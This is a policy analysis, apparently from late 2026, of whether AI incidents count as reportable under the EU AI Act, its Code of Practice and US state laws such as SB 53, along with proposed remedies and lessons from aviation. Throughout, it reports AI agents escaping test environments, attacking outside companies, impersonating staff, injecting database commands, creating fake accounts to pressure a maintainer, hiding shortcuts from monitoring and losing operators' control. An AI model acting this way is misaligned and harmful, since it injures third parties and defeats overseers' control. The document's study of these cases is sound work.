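OpenAI seems to have met that deadline. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. For OpenAI, that presumably means before its 21 July announcement.

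Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The case for applying the Act would be weaker if the research model had been the only one involved. A company that hadn't signed the Code would also have no five-day deadline for reporting breaches. OpenAI's notification doesn't settle the disagreement with Küsters, because a company can report an event without accepting that it had to.

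### RubyGems and the German wiki

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light in September. Both happened in the spring, before the Hugging Face breach, and were less serious.

Independent security researchers revealed the first, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw.

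A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident", 18 September). The headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to be reportable.

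On the published facts, OpenAI probably didn't have to file a report under Article 3(49), since nobody has shown that the agents caused any of the four outcomes. Even if the researchers are right, an unsuccessful attempt to exploit a flaw looks more like a near miss. But Soares reported that Brussels thought OpenAI should have reported an incident from May, which may be the RubyGems one. If so, the Commission either interprets the duty more broadly than the wording suggests or knows of harm that isn't public.

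In the second incident, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a filing, and TNW also wrote that OpenAI had filed a report. Ten days after Hennis, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts appear to rely on the same Commission remarks, in which Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box".

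Hennis can't place the wiki incident under any of the four outcomes. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and messages on an abandoned website fall far short of serious damage to property. OpenAI still had good reasons to report the incident, if it did report it. Under the Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and relying on a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad while the company was promising to disclose more.

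Hennis also points out that near misses matter under the Code even though signatories don't have to report them separately. Signatories use them to identify systemic risks and to decide when to update a model's safety report or reassess their whole safety framework. OpenAI may therefore have had to consider both incidents internally, whether or not it had to report them to the AI Office.

### What the European Commission has done

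The Commission was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, but it couldn't fine them yet. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' reporting as summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed in October that the Office had sent such requests to providers of the most advanced models. She said they covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name any company, but Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the recipients.

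Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open the investigations that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

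An investigation might not decide whether the breach was a serious incident. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Assessing risk is a separate duty under Article 55 and doesn't depend on the four outcomes. It would apply here only if the Act covers internal research, which legal experts have questioned because both companies' incidents happened during testing.

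### Other events of 2026

Several other incidents raise the same questions. KQED describes two escapes that developers disclosed. In one, an OpenAI model left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In the other, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, and it then also reached the wider internet. Stanciuc reports that a Claude model attacked three outside organisations during Anthropic's tests. Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

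Google's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model describes a training error that penalised a model when its reasoning mentioned shortcuts. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. That same month, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website.

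The table applies the definitions to the published facts. These are readings of the texts and not official decisions.

| Event | State definition | EU definition, including the Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts to GitHub | Probably not: no known injury or clear deception | Probably not: no known serious harm |
| Mythos breaks out when asked, then goes further | Probably not: no known injury, and the test invited an escape | Probably not: no known serious harm |
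| Claude attacks three organisations | Probably not: no known injury | Arguable, as a cybersecurity breach |
| Meta's systems enter outside networks | Probably not: no known injury | Depends on the damage and on whether the Code applies |
| Google's model mentions fewer of its shortcuts | Doubtful: little sign of increased catastrophic risk | No |
| Mythos 5 attacks a software project in the UK test | Probably not: it deceived the maintainer, not Anthropic | Doubtful: the institute says no harm resulted |
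| Claude sends police a false tip | No: it deceived the police, not Anthropic | Probably not: the police site marked the tip as spam |

The fake accounts in the British test are a clearer case of deception than anything in the first public reports of the Hugging Face breach. But they don't qualify under the state laws because the deception wasn't aimed at Anthropic.

Google's case is almost the reverse, because the unmentioned shortcuts could mislead the developer's own monitoring and nobody outside the company needed to be involved. The increased-risk condition is harder to meet, since cheating on a training task doesn't by itself make a catastrophe more likely. Leaving something out of written reasoning may also not count as a deceptive technique, particularly when training had penalised the model for including it.

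The Philadelphia tip went undetected and unreported for two months, a delay the police called unacceptable. Even if the tip had been reportable in California, the delay might have been lawful, because the 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered what its model had done.

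## Which alarming events fall outside the reporting duties?

Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the American states' definition of a critical safety incident by the end of November 2026. Each escape failed at least one of the tests for a reporting duty. It is useful to sort the gaps in these duties by which test failed, because a remedy for one gap often doesn't close another.

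### Events that do too little harm

**Near misses** can fall outside the reporting duties. In October 2026, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, impersonated its staff and tried to inject commands into its database. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they recognised it as a copy and went back to the real site twice. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published accounts that no regulator had asked for. If the attack had destroyed Epoch's records, it might have counted as serious harm to property in the EU. Because it failed, the EU definition doesn't cover it. The state laws don't cover it either, unless the agents also deceived their developer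 in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

**Loss of control without injury.** An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The state laws require a report of lost control only if it causes death or injury, and no injury was known. The EU's Code of Practice might cover the breach as a cyberattack, but the report would go to the AI Office in Brussels, not to Australia.

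**Theft of weights without injury.** In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model, as the company's chief executive confirmed. That model was far below the states' threshold for frontier models. If a frontier model leaked in the same way, its developer would not have to report the leak to the states until someone was hurt. The Code gives signatories five days to report stolen weights, though a signatory could dispute whether this rule covers a leak from a customer's computers.

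**Harm spread over many small events.** OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the chatbot had replied harmfully to 1% of them, that would have been about 12,000 people a week. Under the state laws, these cases can't be added together, because catastrophic harm must come from a single incident. In the EU, one death is enough, but someone has to connect it to the chatbot, and lesser harms can't be combined into a serious one. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for concentrating on one-off failures that involve a single agent.

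Public databases don't make up for this. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built on news reports overrepresent dramatic events, especially those reported in English, and underrepresent chronic and diffuse harms.

### Models and companies outside the rules

**Models below the compute threshold.** In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider the worm more worrying than the Hugging Face breach because it adapted its strategy as it spread and ran on models that anyone can download. Such models were probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a real outbreak would fall outside the state duties. It would come under the EU duty on general-purpose models only if the model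 had systemic risk.

A lower threshold would help less than it seems to. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people run copies on their own computers. The developer has no logs of what those copies do, so the criminal who released the worm would know more about it than anyone else.

**The developer may not know about the harm.** Suppose a warehouse company runs Alder's frontier model on its own servers. The model escapes control and injures a worker, and the company quietly settles the claim. The event fits the state definition, but the duty to report it falls on Alder, which hasn't discovered it. In the EU, the warehouse company would have its own reporting duty only if the system were high-risk, and not before December 2027.

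Even a developer that runs the model itself can learn of an incident late. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic took until late September to detect the false tip that a Claude model had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Sidhu and colleagues explain that signs of an incident are often scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and application developers, so no single organisation sees them all.

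### Events that nobody can trace to a model

Security researchers say OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw in the RubyGems registry. Even if they did, the event fails the causation test because there is too little public evidence to prove it.

Tracing is even harder when several systems contribute. Suppose agents from two companies flood a hospital's switchboard at the same time, each making enough calls to block it, and a caller with a heart attack can't get through and dies. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the question is whether the harm would probably have occurred in that form without the system's fault. Each company can answer that the other's agent would have blocked the line anyway. An authority could argue that the harm wouldn't have occurred "in that form", since two floods of calls aren't quite the same as one, but that is a weak basis for a reporting duty.

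The table assumes that each event has only the defect named.

| Event | Test that fails | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Harm | No report, unless deception shows increased catastrophic risk | No separate report |
| Loss of control, nobody hurt | Harm | No report, unless damage exceeds $1 billion | Arguable under the Code, as a cybersecurity breach |
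| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Harm | No report | Report under the Code only |
| Many small harms | Harm | No report | Report only those that are serious individually |
| Model below the threshold | Model | No duty; California and Illinois encourage a report | Report only if designated or part of a high-risk system |
| Harm known only to the deployer | Company and clock | No report | Deployer's duty for high-risk systems only, from December 2027 |
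| Cause unknown | Causation | No report | No report, unless a link is reasonably likely |

Other American laws cover a few of these events. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the federal rule that public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and the laws in all 50 states on breaches of personal data. It concludes that a company that finds alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no such law applies.

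One American federal text doesn't require harm for an event to count as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits or oversight its operator imposed. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) Hoefer applies the definition to an episode in which a Claude model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, but the episode still looks like a control incident.

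The guidance also defines near misses and lists notifying the government among its practices, but it is voluntary. It excludes AI agents that act on an attacker's instructions. A person stealing a model's weights also falls outside the definition, because no AI agent has acted.

### The circularity argument

Arnold and Llerena object that the deception category in the state laws requires a developer to know too much before it reports. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

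1. Deception is reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.
2. Judging this takes facts such as how hard the test environment was to escape, which safeguards were off, and whether the model tried to hide what it did.
3. Often only an investigation can supply those facts.
4. The purpose of a report is to produce such information, so the law makes the report depend on its own result.

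In the Hugging Face breach, for example, California's emergency services office gave its view before METR reported the faked logs. Without METR's voluntary investigation, the best evidence of deception might never have become public.

The objection applies to triggers that require a conclusion, such as increased risk, or that use concepts experts dispute, such as deception and loss of control. A developer can often detect other triggers, such as a death or the copying of its model's weights, before it understands the cause. New York and Illinois reduce the problem by requiring only a reasonable belief, but a developer still needs some evidence about the risk to form one.

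Securities law also ties the reporting deadline to a company's own conclusion, giving a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. But the Securities and Exchange Commission requires the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The state AI laws have no similar duty to decide whether an event qualifies.

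Arnold and Llerena would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient grounds for a report, but not necessary ones. They would add events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that demonstrate a safety failure. Whether an event is unexpected is also a judgement, and a developer could always claim to have expected it, but the developer can at least make that judgement on the first day.

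### Two sets of remedies

The think tank GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers and through disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
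2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

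The recommendation on internal use would change more in the EU than in the states, which already cover it. Independent investigation would address the circularity problem most directly, provided that an observable event is enough to start one. Attribution and data retention would help with events that nobody can trace. OpenAI revealed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and a reliable identifier on the agents' traffic might have shown much sooner whose they were. But an agent that can forge credentials might also forge an identifier, so the identifiers would have to be hard to tamper with.

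None of the seven is aimed at models below the compute threshold or at harm spread over many people. Matias and Zhang address the first gap in a memo on New York's RAISE Act, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has, because training compute doesn't indicate any of these. They would also extend reporting along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see incidents that involve the model.

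The memo also warns that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. A longer list of reportable events wouldn't help if the model's account of an event is false. Matias and Zhang therefore want standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows, along with cheaper ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

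Supply-chain reporting would cover very many companies. Matias and Zhang cite hundreds of thousands of agent tools in circulation by early 2026, and more than four million users of a single agent system from Meta. A duty on everyone who runs an agent would be unenforceable. A duty limited to dangerous settings, such as hospitals and power grids, seems feasible, though it would closely resemble the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems.

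### The case for narrow triggers

The volume of reports is a concern. If Alder's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and got around a restriction in one of every 100,000, a duty to report each case would produce 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, from one company. Most would describe an agent that opened a file it shouldn't have, and a small state office might miss an important report among them.

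Deadlines add to the burden of reporting because they fall while engineers are still trying to stop the problem. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, warns that a developer may be accused of inaccuracy if it reports early and may miss the deadline if it waits. The firm found no safe harbour for preliminary reports made in good faith. This worry can lead a developer to wait, as OpenAI did over the Medicare breach. It later apologised for finishing its internal investigation first instead of sharing preliminary findings.

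Reports can also do damage if they leak. A full account of how an agent escaped would help an attacker. Hoefer adds that a record of what engineers knew, and when, is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In California, such a record could also show that a large developer had broken its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for that.

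The most serious objection to broad reporting duties is that they put careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer that searches its logs finds events it must report, and so appears less safe than a less careful rival that finds none. Arnold and Llerena accept a version of this objection. They note that a company gains by skipping risk assessments if a duty applies only after it has carried one out and the law sets no minimum for assessments. They propose minimum requirements for assessments, periodic reports for less urgent events, and anonymous or combined reports where possible.

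A narrow duty could also leave developers to share near misses voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, separates formal incident reporting from information sharing, in which a developer might informally brief an agency on a new capability or early test results. Events in 2026 give limited support for relying on voluntary sharing. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. But according to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

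### Evidence from aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of approach instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, and it now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about events in which nobody was hurt.

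Its design answers several of the objections above. Reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes names before sharing anything. The aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reported within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't get this protection.

Denmark provides a rough test of how much protection matters. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year when they risked punishment. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory but confidential and free of penalties, and they filed more than 900 in the first year. This compares one small country before and after a law that changed several things at once, but such a large increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

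But collecting data on near misses isn't enough if nobody acts on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators counted earlier close calls there. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The regulator had this data before the collision but hadn't acted on the pattern.

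### Evidence from cybersecurity

Britain's data protection regulator saw the surge in reports that critics of broad reporting duties predict. It received about 14,000 breach reports in the first year of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, up from about 3,300 the year before. Of the roughly 12,000 cases it closed, over 82% required no action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5% led to a fine or an improvement plan. That still left about 2,100 cases in which the organisation had to act. The regulator had several hundred staff, more than any state AI office is likely to have.

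The best cost figures come from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. In 2024 it proposed a reporting rule for about 316,000 organisations in critical infrastructure and expected about 210,000 reports by 2033. It put the cost to industry at $1.4 billion, or about $6,700 per report. Learning the rule made up the largest share, followed by preserving data and then submitting the reports. If these proportions carry over to AI, GovAI's data-retention proposal could cost companies more than its proposal on near misses. Either cost would be small compared with the roughly $140 million that one frontier training run might cost.

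Experience in both fields suggests that a broad reporting duty can work if someone sorts the reports and if reporting is safer for the reporter than staying silent. The state AI laws do poorly at making reporting safe. Illinois sends every report directly to the attorney general, who can sue the company, whereas American pilots report to an agency that can't punish them. The pilots' system would also be difficult to copy, because removing names from reports does little to hide an AI developer when there are only a handful, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots.

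Protecting those who report incidents doesn't make companies look for them. Aviation addresses this separately by requiring airliners to carry flight recorders, so the evidence exists whether or not the airline wants it.

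## Can developers profit from the differences between definitions?

Developers could avoid or delay a duty in at least six ways by arranging their models, companies or releases so that a weaker definition applies. This is known as compliance arbitrage. There is little public evidence that any developer has done it on purpose. Developers have delayed releases in the EU, but mostly because of data protection law. A watchdog accuses OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules.

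| Form of arbitrage | What permits it | What limits it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model under a compute line | SB 53's threshold; the EU's one-third test for modifications | Later training counts; the Commission can designate smaller models | Merely possible |
| Dividing training among affiliates | SB 53 looks at the compute that one "person" uses | Revenue counts across the whole group | Merely possible |
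| Delaying or withholding an EU release | The AI Act's duties depend on market placement | Another company's product can bring the model into the EU | Delays documented, but not to avoid the AI Act |
| Classing an event as part of an evaluation | SB 53's exception for deception tests | The test must be designed to elicit deception | Merely possible |
| Choosing which authority to tell | SB 53's 24-hour rule and federal substitute | The substitute must be at least roughly as strict | Merely possible |
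| Writing lenient risk thresholds | SB 53 sets no minimum | Developers must follow their frameworks and justify changes | Weaker promises documented; breaches alleged |

### Staying under a compute line

Section 22757.11(i) of SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 to avoid this. It would give up about 6% of its compute if it had planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and 90% if it had planned to use 10^27. Only developers whose plans are close to the threshold have much reason to do this.

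Later training also counts toward the 10^26 limit, so a developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would have only 10^24 left for improving the model, about 1% of what it had already used.

If developers were limiting training compute to stay outside a definition, their models would bunch just below its threshold. Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to show such a pattern.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model could keep the compute it uses under a third of the original model's, but it would have to be careful about how it described the result. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the AI Act requires, has a field for model dependencies, where OpenAI states that Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model. A company that passed off a new model as a small modification would have to put that claim in writing.

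### Dividing the work within a corporate group

SB 53 combines the revenue of companies under common control, but it doesn't expressly combine their compute. AGORA's copy of the law defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose one Alder subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with the same amount. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither subsidiary has passed the threshold alone, so Alder could argue that neither is a frontier developer.

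A court would probably reject this, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, and a parent company that directed both runs has arguably used all of the compute itself.

OpenAI's summary lists OpenAI Ireland Ltd as Astra's provider. American technology companies often use Irish subsidiaries for their European business, and nothing suggests that OpenAI did so to avoid a duty. The choice could still affect fines, because the AI Act's cap on them depends partly on the provider's worldwide turnover. A company could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts, though the Commission would probably count the whole group's, as it does in competition cases.

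### Delaying or withholding an EU release

A developer might try to avoid the AI Act's duties by not releasing a model in the EU. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on how often this happens. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

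GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases in the two markets to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing power or language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays.

Some companies explained why they delayed or withheld products in the EU. Meta told the news site Axios in July 2024 that it would keep an upcoming multimodal model out of the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Apple blamed its delay that year on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Fortune (2025) listed both companies' products among the delayed launches, along with OpenAI's video tool Sora, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

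Delays have become rarer. GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, and suggests that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier. But its data stop before August, when the AI Act's rules on these models became enforceable and the Commission gained the power to evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). If the Act causes delays, they are more likely to appear after that date.

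Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) describes one such wait, in September. The delay alone does not show that Anthropic was avoiding the Act, since American export controls had forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for part of the summer.

Withholding a release is also an unreliable way to avoid the Act. Another company's product can bring the model into the EU, and Andrš warns that the Act may cover even in-house models. By withholding the release, the developer gives up its European customers.

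### Calling an event part of an evaluation

Under section 22757.11(d)(4) of SB 53, a developer doesn't have to report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Alder could exploit this by labelling all its internal coding work a continuous deception test. The law doesn't require developers to register tests in advance, so the attorney general would have to judge from Alder's own records whether the test was genuine.

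SB 53 bans misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so Alder would take a risk if it publicly described an event as part of a test. The ban is a weaker deterrent if Alder decides this internally and never makes a statement about it.

No developer is known to have profited from the differences. Even KQED, which read the exception broadly, didn't report that OpenAI had relied on it after the Hugging Face breach.

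A developer could also delay its transparency report by calling a release an "evaluation", because giving a model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment. GovAI notes that several models, including GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, went only to selected organisations in 2026. If such organisations mainly use a model for their own work, the developer has deployed the model, even if it calls the organisations testers.

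### Choosing which authority to tell

When an incident puts lives in imminent danger, section 22757.13(c) lets the developer give its 24-hour warning to any appropriate authority, such as the police. The ordinary duty to report incidents within 15 days is "subject to" that rule, so a developer might argue that a call to the FBI replaces its report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The better reading is that the developer must make both reports, because the office needs them for its yearly summary. New York's act expressly requires both.

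The office can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules. A developer that opts in follows the federal text, even if that text doesn't require it to report anything to California. This gives developers only limited relief, because the federal standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and breaking them counts as breaking SB 53.

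A secrecy clause in a federal defence contract might keep a developer from filing a report, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. Most contracts probably wouldn't prevent a report, since the state's form requires so little information.

### Risk thresholds that developers write themselves

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to describe how it sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not to set them at any particular level. A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can change it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which the law doesn't require to be a good one. The developer could arguably release a model under looser rules up to 30 days before explaining them.

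According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain red lines, KQED reported in July 2026. SB 53 may add to the pressure to weaken commitments, because a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. But competition could explain the changes just as well.

#### The Midas Project's allegations

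The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, days after the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework as a precaution. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put those safeguards in place.

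OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The quoted phrase came from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the report was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

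The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's tests and internal experts found none, but the company admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but its case is weaker because it published the clarification alongside a model that would have violated the framework under the stricter reading. It could have amended the framework beforehand and published its reasons.

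In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. This dispute was over OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, which says the company will assign each new model a risk tier in four categories: cyber offence, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the published safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

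OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework instead of the newer framework, which it said explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. It had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework.

This reply works better for some risk categories than for others. OpenAI can argue that its cybersecurity assessment, under another name, provides the risk summary that SB 53 requires in a transparency report. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, OpenAI either didn't assess that risk or left the assessment out of its reports, and both would be hard to reconcile with the law.

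#### The official response

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, neither the office nor a court had publicly ruled on the allegations. The question of safeguards came up again after the Hugging Face breach, when Fortune (2026) reported that experts doubted OpenAI had properly protected its large-scale internal use of models against misalignment.

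California then sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. The Midas Project made a similar charge, but the complaint centres on the Hugging Face hack. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

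Lawsuits limit what developers can gain from exploiting differences between definitions, because SB 53 leaves other laws in force. A company that stays outside SB 53's definitions can still be sued for nuisance.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of these cases injured anyone, none met SB 53's loss-of-control definition. OpenAI would then have avoided dozens of reports without changing its practices, which suggests that the narrow definition matters more than attempts to exploit it.

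### Building one procedure to the strictest rule

A developer that operates in many places has a practical reason not to exploit the differences, because following one procedure during an incident is easier than working out which of several laws apply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law. The EU regime might therefore seem the natural basis for a global procedure.

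However, no text is the strictest on every point. A procedure that satisfied all of them would need New York's 72-hour deadline, the American states' deception category, the duty to report stolen weights in the EU's Code of Practice, and the EU's two-day deadline for serious disruption of infrastructure.

Filing an unnecessary report can be cheap compared with the risk of a fine. CISA's proposed cybersecurity rule would cost about $6,700 per report, and California's maximum fine is $1 million:

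$6,700 ÷ $1,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

On these figures, a large developer should report whenever it thinks the chance of being fined the maximum for staying silent is above 0.7%. But the figures leave out the chance that the report is used as evidence in a lawsuit, and losing that lawsuit could cost far more than the fine. In its complaint, California already uses OpenAI's admission about its 80 losses of control against the company.

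OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence for the strictest-rule effect. It uses one framework for both California and the EU, and it told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach although it was doubtful whether the rules required this. But the Commission found the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, and California accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents. A single procedure may therefore standardise deadlines and forms more than it makes companies candid.

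### Does stricter law protect large developers?

Large developers sometimes ask for stricter law. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but asked California to extend the law in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, said the extra staff, technology and internal policies could create a "moat" around established companies, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

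OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier, in a letter warning California's governor that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but early-stage teams often couldn't. It has since said that its own new safeguards added great cost and delay to its research.

The charge is weak as SB 53 stands, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to large developers. It would be stronger if California applied costly security and monitoring requirements to every frontier developer, because they would burden a company that can afford a frontier training run but has little revenue the most.

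OpenAI could also benefit without driving anyone out of the market. It has already paid for stronger safeguards after its own breach, so a law that made Google, Anthropic and Meta do the same would remove a cost disadvantage. OpenAI's self-interest in supporting the law would not be a reason for California to reject it.

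## What have efforts to align the definitions achieved?

The American states have agreed on most of the wording and thresholds of their incident rules, but they agree much less on deadlines, forms and who receives the reports. From January 2027, one incident that fits their shared definition could require a frontier developer to report to four state bodies under two different deadlines.

### Convergence among the states

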